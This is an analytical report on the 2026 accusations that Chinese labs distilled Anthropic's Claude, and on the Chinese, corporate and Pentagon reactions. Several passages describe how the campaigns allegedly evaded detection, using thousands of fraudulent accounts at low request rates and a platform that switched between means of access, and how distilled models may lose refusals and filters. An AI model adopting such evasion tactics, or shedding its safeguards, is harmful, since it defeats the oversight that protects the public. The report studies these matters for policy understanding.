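Claude's safeguards plausibly would not carry over to a model distilled from it. A lab that wants better coding ability will keep the code that works and discard refusals, so its training data will contain few examples of Claude declining a dangerous request. The data also won't include the filters that a company runs alongside its model.

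But a developer can add its own safeguards to a model that hasn't inherited Claude's. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was using Claude to help its models avoid politically sensitive subjects. That is a kind of restriction, but it isn't evidence of how the same models handle questions about pathogens.

The danger also depends on which skills distillation transfers. Of those Anthropic listed, coding is directly relevant to cyberattacks. The connection with biological weapons is much weaker, because no one alleged that the companies had asked Claude about biology, and any replies they collected had already passed Claude's safeguards. A model that reasons better in general might still be more useful to a weapon-maker, which was presumably Anthropic's concern.

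All of this remained inference in February. Anthropic reported no safety test of a DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model and no case of military use. On military use, Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, which documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts are evidence that a commercial lab's models can reach the military, but not evidence about distillation. The military could buy such systems however DeepSeek had trained its models, and DeepSeek accounted for only about one per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

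The claim about safeguards would be easier to check. The three companies have released the weights of many of their models, so outside researchers can measure how often these models refuse dangerous requests. Showing that distillation caused a poor result would also require a comparison model trained in the same way but without Claude's replies, which probably only the companies could supply.

In April the White House went further than Anthropic had. According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". This wording treats a side effect as an intention. The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property* quotes a further charge, that the campaigns undo mechanisms keeping models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That charge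 would give critics in Beijing a strong example of an American security argument mixed with ideology.

### Xiao Qian on security and openness

The most developed Chinese version of the objection appeared in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published in the South China Morning Post on 23 April, the day of the White House memo. Xiao wrote the article as deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

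Xiao describes distillation as an ordinary technique of unclear legal status, which American firms have also used on one another. In Xiao's account, American policymakers and companies then recast it as a danger by pointing to possible uses in cyber operations, disinformation and war. Xiao sees this as part of a larger shift in Washington's concerns, from the ethics and harms of AI to strategic competition. Xiao attributes the anxiety partly to the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, and argues that slowing a competitor has become almost as important as staying ahead.

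Xiao argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have become "gatekeepers of frontier AI capabilities". In Xiao's view, security concerns now determine who may use advanced technology and on what terms, which lets the companies raise barriers against rivals in the name of the national interest. Much of the burden falls on developing countries, which must either accept the rules of somebody else's system or find the money and time to build their own. Xiao calls the general tendency "excessive securitisation" and expects it to split the world's technology into blocs.

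In international relations, securitisation means turning an issue into a security threat by describing it as one. Jiang Qimeng and Zhu Xuezhong (2022) applied the concept to patents and technology transfer in *大国竞争中的知识产权安全化及中国的政策选择* (roughly, "The securitisation of intellectual property in great-power competition and China's policy choices"). They argue that a state first casts its rival as an enemy and then presents the flow of knowledge to that rival as a threat to its own survival. Xiao makes much the same argument about distillation.

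This account of how the dispute grew is largely right. Anthropic does restrict Claude on national security grounds, it competes with the companies it accused, and a rule that protects the public can also protect a business. But describing something as a threat doesn't settle whether it is one. Xiao's essay never examines the claim about safeguards or mentions the fraudulent accounts, and it sets aside whether American beliefs about China's conduct are "fully substantiated or not". The point about developing countries applies better to chip rules that sort nations into tiers than to a ban on distillation, under which customers in supported countries can still use Claude for nearly everything else.

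### China's own export controls

China's commerce ministry restricted exports to 40 Japanese organisations on 24 February, the day Mao Ning told AFP she was not familiar with Anthropic's accusations. When the Japanese broadcaster NHK asked about the restrictions at the same briefing, Mao said China had acted to "safeguard national security and interests" and to stop Japan from remilitarising and acquiring nuclear weapons, and she called the measures "completely legitimate, justified and lawful", according to China's Foreign Ministry.

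China's commerce ministry barred 20 organisations, among them a Mitsubishi shipbuilder, from receiving Chinese dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications (MOFCOM, 2026). It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because China could not verify who would use the goods or for what. Suppliers to organisations on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The ministry stressed that it had named only a few organisations, that ordinary trade would continue, and that those on the watch list could apply to be removed.

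Each of the embassy's complaints could also be made about these measures. They forbid organisations in other countries to pass on Chinese-made goods to the listed Japanese buyers, and Beijing calls similar American restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction". They also grew out of a political dispute. China Daily wrote that they built on earlier controls, which China had imposed in response to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about possible military intervention in the Taiwan Strait. The reason for listing Subaru is close to the American reason for withholding chips. Chris McGuire, another former White House official, told Reuters that Washington could not expect Chinese AI companies to obey conditions that barred them from helping the military.

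Beijing also defines national security broadly. Its May 2025 white paper, available in a rough translation in *New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025), lists 20 fields, from food and culture to the deep sea and artificial intelligence, but denies that this overstretches the concept. It puts the security of the political system first. Blanchette observes in *Ideological Security as National Security* that Beijing, unlike democratic governments, treats ideology as an integral part of national security, so it is odd for Beijing to accuse others of "drawing ideological lines."

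China can reply that its February lists named 40 organisations and covered only dual-use goods, whereas the American rules bar Blackwell chips from an entire country. That difference matters, but it has since shrunk. In June, according to a later MOFCOM statement, the ministry added another 40 Japanese organisations, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, a research body. In July it restricted 14 European organisations the day after the EU had put 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies on a sanctions list. MOFCOM again cited national security, but the matching numbers make the restrictions look more like retaliation.

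This inconsistency means that China accepts the principle behind export controls and is arguing about their limits, though its objection may still be right. Xie Feng asked for limits without saying where they should be. Under a reasonable limit, a government should be able to name the harm, explain how the restricted goods or services would cause it, offer some evidence that the people it restricts are involved, and leave other trade alone. It should also be willing to accept its rival applying the same rule. Outsiders can't always apply this test, because the evidence may be secret. For example, the official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips would not say how the government knew.

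By this standard, the ban on Blackwells has a clear enough purpose, and the dispute is over its breadth. China's restrictions on a warship builder meet the standard fairly easily, but whether those on Subaru do depends on whether China seriously tried to verify the end use. Anthropic identified a harm from lost safeguards and a believable way for it to happen, but in February it lacked evidence from the models themselves. That would justify testing the models, and perhaps refusing to serve the companies, more readily than sanctions.

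China applied similar reasoning to AI in October, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry partly wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, a danger much like the one Anthropic had raised in February. The draft is fairly narrow, exempting technology that is already public and access to Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Foreign companies could therefore still query those models and train on the replies without breaking Chinese export law.

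## What DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI said

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI seem to have issued no formal response to the accusations in February or March 2026. China's diplomats could repeat an existing position on technology and security, but only the companies could say from their own records whether they had trained models on Claude's replies.

### Requests for comment

The companies had not replied to Reuters or Fox News when each outlet published its first story, but it was the middle of the night in Beijing, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of what they intended. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on misuse of its models, told Fox News that naming the companies might prompt government action, or at least engagement with the companies. The White House acted in April, and if the companies engaged with Anthropic, they did so privately.

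A slightly later Chinese report, Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, states that Moonshot and MiniMax "have not issued formal responses". It does not state whether DeepSeek had responded, and mentions only the company's recent research papers, its open releases and a new model, V4, then in limited testing. The article appeared on an online brokerage's website with no named author or original publisher, and a few stray Chinese words in the English suggest a machine translation.

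Moonshot did speak to reporters at about this time, but about its finances. It told them that it would soon close a funding round of more than $700 million, led by Alibaba, Tencent and two other investors, a little over a month after raising $500 million. It was already seeking a further round at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion. It also said that its model Kimi K2.5 had brought in more revenue in its first 20 days than the company had earned in all of 2025, but Deep News gives no figure for either period.

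MiniMax had released its model M2.5 shortly before the Spring Festival. Within a week it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. M2.5 was processing 3.07 trillion tokens a week there.

All of this is publicity, and much of it describes the weeks before Anthropic's post. Deep News presented it as a reply, writing that the companies seemed to prefer "to let data and results speak for themselves". It pointed out that MiniMax's M2.5 scored 80.2 per cent on a well-known programming test, against 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at a twentieth of the cost. These results can't settle whether the accusation is true, because either good engineering or training on 13 million of Claude's answers could produce a cheap model that programs almost as well as Claude.

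### What can one infer from silence?

Silence is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty companies stay silent more often than innocent ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of guilty companies and 70 per cent of innocent ones would say nothing after such an accusation. Someone who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of guilt from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. That change is small, and it would be smaller if the two rates were closer.

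An innocent company may well have been about as likely to stay silent as a guilty one, because it also had good reasons to say nothing. A denial would have prolonged the coverage while Moonshot was raising money. To deny the charge safely, a company would also have had to find out what its employees and contractors had bought from resellers, which takes longer than a news cycle. A guilty company also had to worry that Anthropic held the logs and could publish more of them. None of the three would have wanted to make a statement that American officials could later use to justify sanctions.

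The three companies had not given their own version of events, so Chinese commentators who defended them in February were not repeating anything the companies had said. The companies had not claimed, for example, that the accounts belonged to somebody else, or that they had bought Claude's answers from a third party in good faith.

These excuses explain less the longer a company stays silent. By April, Congress was discussing sanctions, which made a truthful denial more valuable, but the three companies still did not answer Reuters. In July, according to CSET's summary, China's commerce ministry flatly rejected the notion that Chinese companies had distilled American models, going further on the three companies' behalf than they had themselves.

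### MiniMax's shares

Of the three companies, only MiniMax has a share price that might have reflected the accusation. Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, that MiniMax's shares fell by more than 13 per cent on 23 February and had risen 5.5 per cent to HK$886.50 by late the next morning.

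The share price fell on 23 February, before Anthropic published its post. Trading in Hong Kong ends at about 4 p.m., and the post appeared ten hours later. Unless word had leaked, investors who sold that day did not know about the accusation. The price rose on 24 February, the first day of trading after the post.

The rise doesn't show that investors dismissed the charge either. Shares in Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, fell by nearly 23 per cent on the 23rd and rose by 15.9 per cent the next morning, though Anthropic had not accused it of anything. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong a day before MiniMax, and both stocks were probably moving with investor sentiment about Chinese AI companies in general.

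By late morning Zhipu had recovered a little over half of the previous day's loss and MiniMax a little over a third. The accusation may have held MiniMax back, but the difference could easily be noise, since it comes from one morning's trading in two volatile stocks. Zhipu's own problems also complicate the comparison. That weekend it had admitted to managing a launch badly and publicly appealed for more processors, and analysts quoted by Lv and Zhang blamed this for the change in investor sentiment toward it.

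### What a listed company must disclose

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance also requires a listed company to disclose "inside information" as soon as reasonably practicable. This is specific information about the company that people who trade its shares do not generally know, and that would be likely to affect the share price materially if they did.

Anthropic's accusation was public, so it was not inside information, but the facts behind it might have been. If MiniMax had known, for example, that its next model depended on Claude's answers and that losing them would delay the launch by months, it would have had to consider whether this would matter to investors. It might well have mattered, since by Lv and Zhang's figures MiniMax had lost about $1.3 billion in four years and its value rested largely on future models. But a company that had used Claude's answers and could manage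 without them might reasonably have decided that it had nothing to announce.

The exchange can also question a company about unusual movements in its shares and order it to make an announcement if it thinks investors are trading on false information. Companies whose financial year ends in December, as MiniMax's does, must publish their results by the end of March. Their annual reports must describe the main risks they face, but they can do so with a general sentence about intellectual property disputes or reliance on outside suppliers. None of these rules requires a company to confirm or deny an allegation just because a competitor made it.

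### What visitors heard

The closest to an inside account is Kevin Xu's June essay in Interconnected, which followed a trip to most of China's leading labs, including the three that Anthropic had accused. Xu assumes that the three did what Anthropic alleged and infers that the reason was a shortage of good data. He calls the practice "almost an act of desperation (and probably some laziness too)", but quotes no admission or denial.

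Xu learned the reason for the shortage on the trip. American labs buy much of their training material from specialist firms such as Scale and Surge, which pay software engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. Xu found no comparable industry in China. A researcher at one unnamed lab said the team had tried Chinese suppliers, but the quality was too unreliable to be worth the time. Claude's step-by-step reasoning would fill that gap quickly. This gives the companies a believable motive, though other independent labs were presumably short of data too, and Anthropic had not accused them.

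Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three senior Moonshot researchers in Beijing on 26 April. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville writes that they too said they were short of data. Colville left with no sense of how they got round the shortage. Both writers travelled in groups that spring, possibly the same one, so their accounts may not be independent.

One of the researchers also told Colville that after the launch of Kimi K2 in July 2025, the team had switched to writing its software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This appears to describe a breach of Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. It does not confirm the accusation, because writing software with Claude isn't distillation, and users can set Claude Code to run on other companies' models, including Kimi. Colville reports no remark by the researchers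 on the accusation, warns that Moonshot was on a "charm offensive", and says the meeting doesn't settle whether the extraction took place.

The accusation doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Colville cites a March Wall Street Journal report that put Moonshot's valuation at $18 billion, well above the range it sought in February.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for this purpose, which switched quickly between means of access to avoid detection. Moonshot had not commented by the following day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026).

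Anthropic's language had also grown stronger. Its February post did not use the word "theft", but its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, now thanked Kratsios and described illicit distillation as "IP theft and industrial espionage".

One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, did reply, reposting Kratsios's message with a joke. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, surely a Guinness world record. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported the post in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (roughly, "White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic; Kimi employee hits back"). It is the most specific defence that anyone at the accused companies is known to have offered, but it was a personal post, and nothing in the report suggests that Moonshot had approved it.

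Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, also said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert doubted the charge for a different reason, saying that if training on a better model's answers were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by distilling it, but that this wasn't happening.

The timing rules out less than Xia implied. A lab can spend a few days training a nearly finished model on new material. Kratsios's statement would then be true, but that training would explain very little of K3's strength. Fable also existed before 1 July, since American officials had held up its release over security concerns. Someone might have gained access early, though SiliconANGLE quotes no evidence from Kratsios that Moonshot did. Xia's joke also doesn't address the alleged platform.

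It also concerns only Fable. Colville reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 and concluded that its training had included data from an older Claude model but not from Fable. If that is right, Kratsios was wrong about which model was used, and Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude, looks somewhat more likely to be true. This support is limited because Claude's answers circulate widely. Colville found collections on a public website that their sellers or authors advertised as Fable outputs for use in distillation. A model can pick up traces of Claude from such material even if its developer never opened an account. That could also explain the screenshots users posted in July, in which K3 introduced itself as Claude.

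### The charge that Kimi passed questions to Claude

Anthropic next accused Moonshot, in a 154-page report of 10 September, of sending some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as Kimi's. 林 (2026) summarised the details for a Taiwanese news site in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (roughly, "Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it, raising doubts about the independence of Chinese AI"). Over ten days, Anthropic observed nearly 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts that it judged fraudulent, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent an average of fewer than six requests per day, a rate at which no single account would stand out.

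The report also said that Moonshot had kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Only this part of the charge is distillation. As 林 explains, a distilled model answers on its own once trained, whereas a service that forwards questions needs Claude every time. Anyone who judged Kimi by its online service might therefore have been judging Claude, although people who ran Kimi's downloaded weights on their own machines would not have been. How much this matters depends on what share of Kimi's traffic Moonshot forwarded, which can't be determined from the figure of 300,000. Moonshot did have a possible motive. Colville notes that on 19 July it had limited access to K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

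Anthropic similarly said that DeepSeek had picked out certain users who reached DeepSeek's models through other companies' programming assistants and forwarded their requests to Claude. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin (财新网), also lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the accused companies.

Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林. Moonshot's refusal is more informative than its silence in February because it shows that the company received the question and decided not to answer. DeepSeek may not have seen the message in time.

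In February the party complaining of injury was an American competitor, but Anthropic's September report also described a leak of Chinese companies' data. According to the report, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise had given Kimi internal code from several Chinese companies, along with working access credentials, and all of it had gone on to Claude. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that a third party might see their requests. Caixin led with the leak in its headline, which translates roughly as "Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its model for 'distillation' training". The article also cited the commerce ministry's rejection of American charges as baseless, but the ministry had made that statement the day before Anthropic's report came out, in response to the security agencies' advisory.

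Moonshot's refusal to comment counts against it more than its earlier silence did, because an innocent company would have had a strong reason to reassure its customers at this point. But a lawyer might have advised it not to comment whatever the facts, particularly if it expected questions from its own government. Citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported later in September that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged transfer of sensitive user data to Claude. Unlike Anthropic, the regulator can demand the companies' records of where each request went.

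## How Chinese media explained Anthropic's motives

While DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax stayed silent, Chinese journalists and columnists gave their own explanations for Anthropic's accusations. Some thought the company was lobbying Washington for its own advantage, others that it was acting on a sincere fear of powerful AI. In the same week, Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and many wrote with that dispute in mind.

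### ChinaTalk's survey

The main English collection of this commentary is ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, which came out between 27 February and 5 March 2026. ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. On the mainland it drew chiefly on these outlets:

| Outlet | What kind of outlet it is | Main subject of the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Guanxin (关心), a column on Guancha | Nationalist opinion site backed by the venture capitalist Eric X. Li | The distillation accusation |
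| Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), also on Guancha | As above | Both disputes |
| 36Kr (36氪) | Technology news company that listed on Nasdaq in 2019 | The distillation accusation |
| The Paper (澎湃) | General news site of the state-owned Shanghai United Media Group | The Pentagon dispute |
| TMTPost (钛媒体) | Business and technology news site | The Pentagon dispute |
| Weijin Research (未尽研究) | Independent analysis firm | Anthropic's business strategy and the Pentagon dispute |

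Only half of these dealt with distillation at any length. ChinaTalk doesn't explain how it chose them or how many others it read, so readers can't tell what share it means by "many outlets". It summarizes 36Kr's argument in one sentence without quoting it. It also calls irony the most palpable emotion on Chinese social media, but the individual posts it translates come from Taiwanese users of Threads and from PTT, a Taiwanese forum. Readers have to rely on the newsletter's judgement about the mood on the mainland.

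A second survey, the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, appeared after 10 March and covered social media as well as official and semi-official outlets. It found much the same schadenfreude. Because it concentrated on the Pentagon dispute and named few of its sources, it is better evidence of that mood than of any particular explanation of the accusation.

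Some of the Chinese coverage was plain news rather than opinion. Lv and Zhang, writing for Yicai, reported the accusation alongside the day's share prices. AASTOCKS's *Anthropic claims that Chinese AI company "Distill" Claude* (2026), from a Hong Kong market news service, summarised the charge and Anthropic's case for chip controls without suggesting a motive.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a deal with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the Bloomberg editorial *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Yao and Li (2026) of Fudan University write in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* that Claude became the first commercial language model on classified American military networks. Early in 2026, after press reports about Claude's role in military operations, Anthropic told the Pentagon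 that it would not accept the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select their targets autonomously.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Yao and Li wrote that he threatened to requisition the model under a Cold War law or to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The US government had previously kept that label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

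ChinaTalk writes that Hegseth summoned Anthropic and made his demand on 23 February, the day Anthropic published its post. That date fits the summons but not the demand. Fox News wrote in its first report on the accusation, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that Hegseth "is meeting" Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and credited Axios with the news, so the invitation became public at about the same time as the post. Yao and Li date the demand, an ultimatum, to 24 February. Anthropic could therefore have written its post with the meeting in mind, but not in response to the demand.

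Hegseth had set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reported that morning that Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's "best and final" offer. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk. The formal process took longer, and on 4 March Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) still described the label as a threat, as does ChinaTalk's survey.

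### Lobbying to win a contract dispute?

According to ChinaTalk, 36Kr called Anthropic's post a lobbying document timed for the Pentagon negotiations and said it invoked a Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. Journalists elsewhere also noticed the overlap. Open Magazine's headline was *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions*, but the timing alone doesn't show that the dispute motivated the accusations.

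Anthropic was openly lobbying. In its post, it called for "rapid, coordinated action among industry players, policymakers, and the global AI community" and argued that distillation strengthened the case for export controls. 36Kr's further claim that the purpose was to get a better deal with the Pentagon needs evidence.

The timing gives that claim some support. Anthropic published at 1 p.m. in Washington the day before Amodei met Hegseth, and it seems to have had some choice over the date. MiniMax was training a model when Anthropic detected its campaign, the largest of the three. If that model was M2.5, which was released before the holiday, Anthropic had known about the campaign for more than a week before publishing.

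But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had been going on for weeks, so a post on almost any day in February would have coincided with it. OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints earlier in the month, and neither was facing an ultimatum from Hegseth. A wave of disclosures across the industry explains why Anthropic posted in February about as well as the Pentagon talks do, although it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose that particular day.

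It is also unclear how the accusation would have helped Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and a warning that Chinese labs may pass models without safeguards to their military if anything supports the Pentagon's position. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defence analyst whom ChinaTalk also translates, similarly argued that democracies that restrain their own military AI give an advantage to states that don't. Anthropic may have hoped that looking patriotic would protect it from punishment, but if so, the plan failed within four days.

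The post was lobbying, as 36Kr said, but Anthropic's record is another reason to think 36Kr was probably wrong about the purpose. Anthropic had already complained of distillation in September 2025, when it tightened its restrictions, and again to senators that December. It accused more Chinese companies in June and September 2026, and by then it was fighting the Pentagon in court and had no contract talks to influence.

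### A fear of powerful AI in anyone's hands?

Xinzhi Observatory judged Anthropic's motives more favorably than Guanxin, which appears on the same nationalist site and accused Anthropic of being a thief crying thief. In the passage that ChinaTalk translates, the column argues that Amodei fears highly capable AI itself, because anyone who holds a model without constraints could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The column traces this belief to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. It concedes that Anthropic took part in America's story of technological competition with China, but sees the spread of dangerous capabilities as the real worry. In the column's view, Anthropic could therefore both accuse Chinese companies and refuse the Pentagon, drawing "red lines in both directions".

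36Kr's reading can't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, since a company prepared to use any argument to keep its contract would presumably have accepted them. Xinzhi Observatory's account attributes both disputes to one belief and doesn't need a separate explanation for the timing.

Anthropic's red lines were much stricter for Chinese companies than for the American military. It barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude for anything, but let the American military use it on classified networks and objected to only two uses. Someone who thought powerful AI was equally dangerous in every government's hands would not have signed the July 2025 contract.

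Amodei's own words only partly support the Xinzhi Observatory column's view that he bears no hostility to one nation. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, he said the concern was "authoritarian systems of government, wherever they exist". The phrase "wherever they exist" fits that view, but "authoritarian" does not, because he is dividing governments by whether they may be trusted with powerful AI, and China is among those that may not.

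In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. In one scenario the United States has a commanding lead by 2028, and in the other China has drawn level. Anthropic said the second would lead to authoritarian leadership in AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared Anthropic's writing on the subject to religious dogma, held with too little regard for contrary evidence. This judgement is much less friendly than Xinzhi Observatory's, but it also assumes Anthropic is sincere. The belief it describes, that America must stay ahead, is narrower than a fear of AI in anyone's hands.

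According to the Atlantic Council, some Chinese commentators pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its models reached set danger thresholds. They took this as proof that companies put state priorities ahead of their own ethics. The change also weakens Xinzhi Observatory's case, because a company that feared capability above everything would struggle to justify it, unless it believed that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

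### Commercial interest and the power to define

Weijin Research had argued before the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic's safety-first principle was also a "powerful commercial moat", meaning an advantage competitors find hard to copy, especially with business and government customers. Such accounts became more common and less polite over the year. In September TMTPost carried Wang Hanxing's article *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), whose summary line says that Anthropic's "AI safety" looks more and more like a business.

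In February, Deep News suggested that the accusation was a defensive reaction to protect vested interests. State newspapers later made similar arguments about other moves by Anthropic. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, described the May policy paper as an attempt to safeguard the company's commercial interests. In June, the same newspaper's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributed the policy paper to anxiety. After Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation, Global Times interviewed Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian blamed "technological hegemony anxiety" and accused Anthropic of trying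 to "kick away the ladder". The state newspaper articles document the state press's view by early summer and aren't evidence of its view in February.

Anthropic's requests fit a commercial motive, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both hold back its cheaper Chinese competitors. But a company that wanted only to protect its income would have had good reason to sign with the Pentagon, as OpenAI did soon afterwards. By refusing, Anthropic risked losing its contract and, Fortune reported, the business of every company that also worked for the military. It may have expected a better reputation to make up for some of this. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and The Paper put the number at over 550. Even so, Anthropic was risking a lot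 of revenue if its aim was publicity.

Asking for chip controls is weak evidence of motive, because a company worried about its sales and a company worried about the Chinese military would both ask for them.

A June commentary on 36Kr and TMTPost focused on language instead. *急眼的Anthropic炒作蒸馏，背后是叙事权之战* (roughly, "A rattled Anthropic hypes distillation, and behind it is a war over the narrative") identifies contests over the power to define, the power to interpret, and legitimacy. According to the commentary, Anthropic wanted to settle who decides which ways of training a model are acceptable.

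The September essay *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid"), which the business site Huxiu (虎嗅) republished from a WeChat account, argues that Anthropic wanted American law to forbid training on another model's outputs, which would otherwise remain a commercial dispute. It says Anthropic set an "agenda trap" by using the phrase "distillation attack" for three separate matters: breach of contract, fraudulent accounts, and the forwarding of users' requests to Claude. It adds that evidence handed to Congress can frighten investors without ever being tested in court. The essay also calls the Chinese companies' founders clever about technology but foolish about politics, with the exception of ByteDance, which had learned from TikTok's troubles in America and forbade distillation.

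Much of this is true. The word "attack" makes a breach of Anthropic's terms sound like a hostile act, and by April the White House was using similar language about "industrial-scale" campaigns. But Google's security researchers had already written of "distillation attacks" on Gemini, according to Fox News. Anthropic also conceded in the same post that distillation is legitimate, which suggests it did not want the technique itself outlawed. The forwarding charge dates from September, so the bundle that the Huxiu essay describes was not yet complete in February.

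The contest over definitions also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's motive. Anyone who complains about a competitor is asking others to accept a view of what is fair, so the commentators still have to explain why Anthropic wanted its view to win. It might have wanted this for money, for safety, or because it thought it had been cheated. A company whose terms somebody has broken 16 million times has a reason to complain even if it has no hidden motive. Yu Dawei, a columnist for Caixin, took this possibility seriously in June, writing that a breach of contract is still a breach when the customer has paid, and that the AI industry would have no future if paying for access bought a right to unlimited distillation.

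### Irony, and "the wheels of power"

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese social media users were less interested in Anthropic's motives than in its bad luck. The company had urged Washington to restrict Chinese firms and was now about to receive the label Washington had used for firms like Huawei. Users had already nicknamed it "AI Thanos" (AI灭霸), after the comic-book villain, when its February products caused software shares to fall sharply. ChinaTalk also finds it ironic that the American government, which had long warned that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, was punishing a company for refusing to permit those uses.

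Axios made an American version of the joke, noting that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic but had not placed similar restrictions on DeepSeek. All this helps explain why Anthropic got so little sympathy in China when it complained, though it has no bearing on whether the three companies distilled Claude.

The resentment lasted. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in September. Liu wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and did not trust OpenAI, and especially not Anthropic, to provide it.

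Among the more serious writers, the researcher Gao Lingyun, quoted by the Atlantic Council, said the affair showed that "so-called 'national security' has become a political tool". Others argued that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by repeatedly describing AI as a matter of national security, which strengthened the American government's claim to control it. The Atlantic Council points out that American officials have long made the same complaint about Chinese companies, which Chinese law can compel to help the intelligence services, and that Beijing benefits from making American governance look chaotic. It still thinks the commentators found a real contradiction.

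TMTPost went furthest, saying that idealists who "walk a tightrope between commerce and ethics" would end up under "the wheels of power" and that the race to general AI has no neutral zone. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled years ago whether AI companies can limit military use, since Chinese AI companies never claimed a right to do so.

TMTPost's forecast was only partly right. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the label and permanently barred agencies from enforcing the ban. Wallstreetcn reported that Lin called the government's security argument a hollow pretext for punishing a critic. But an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

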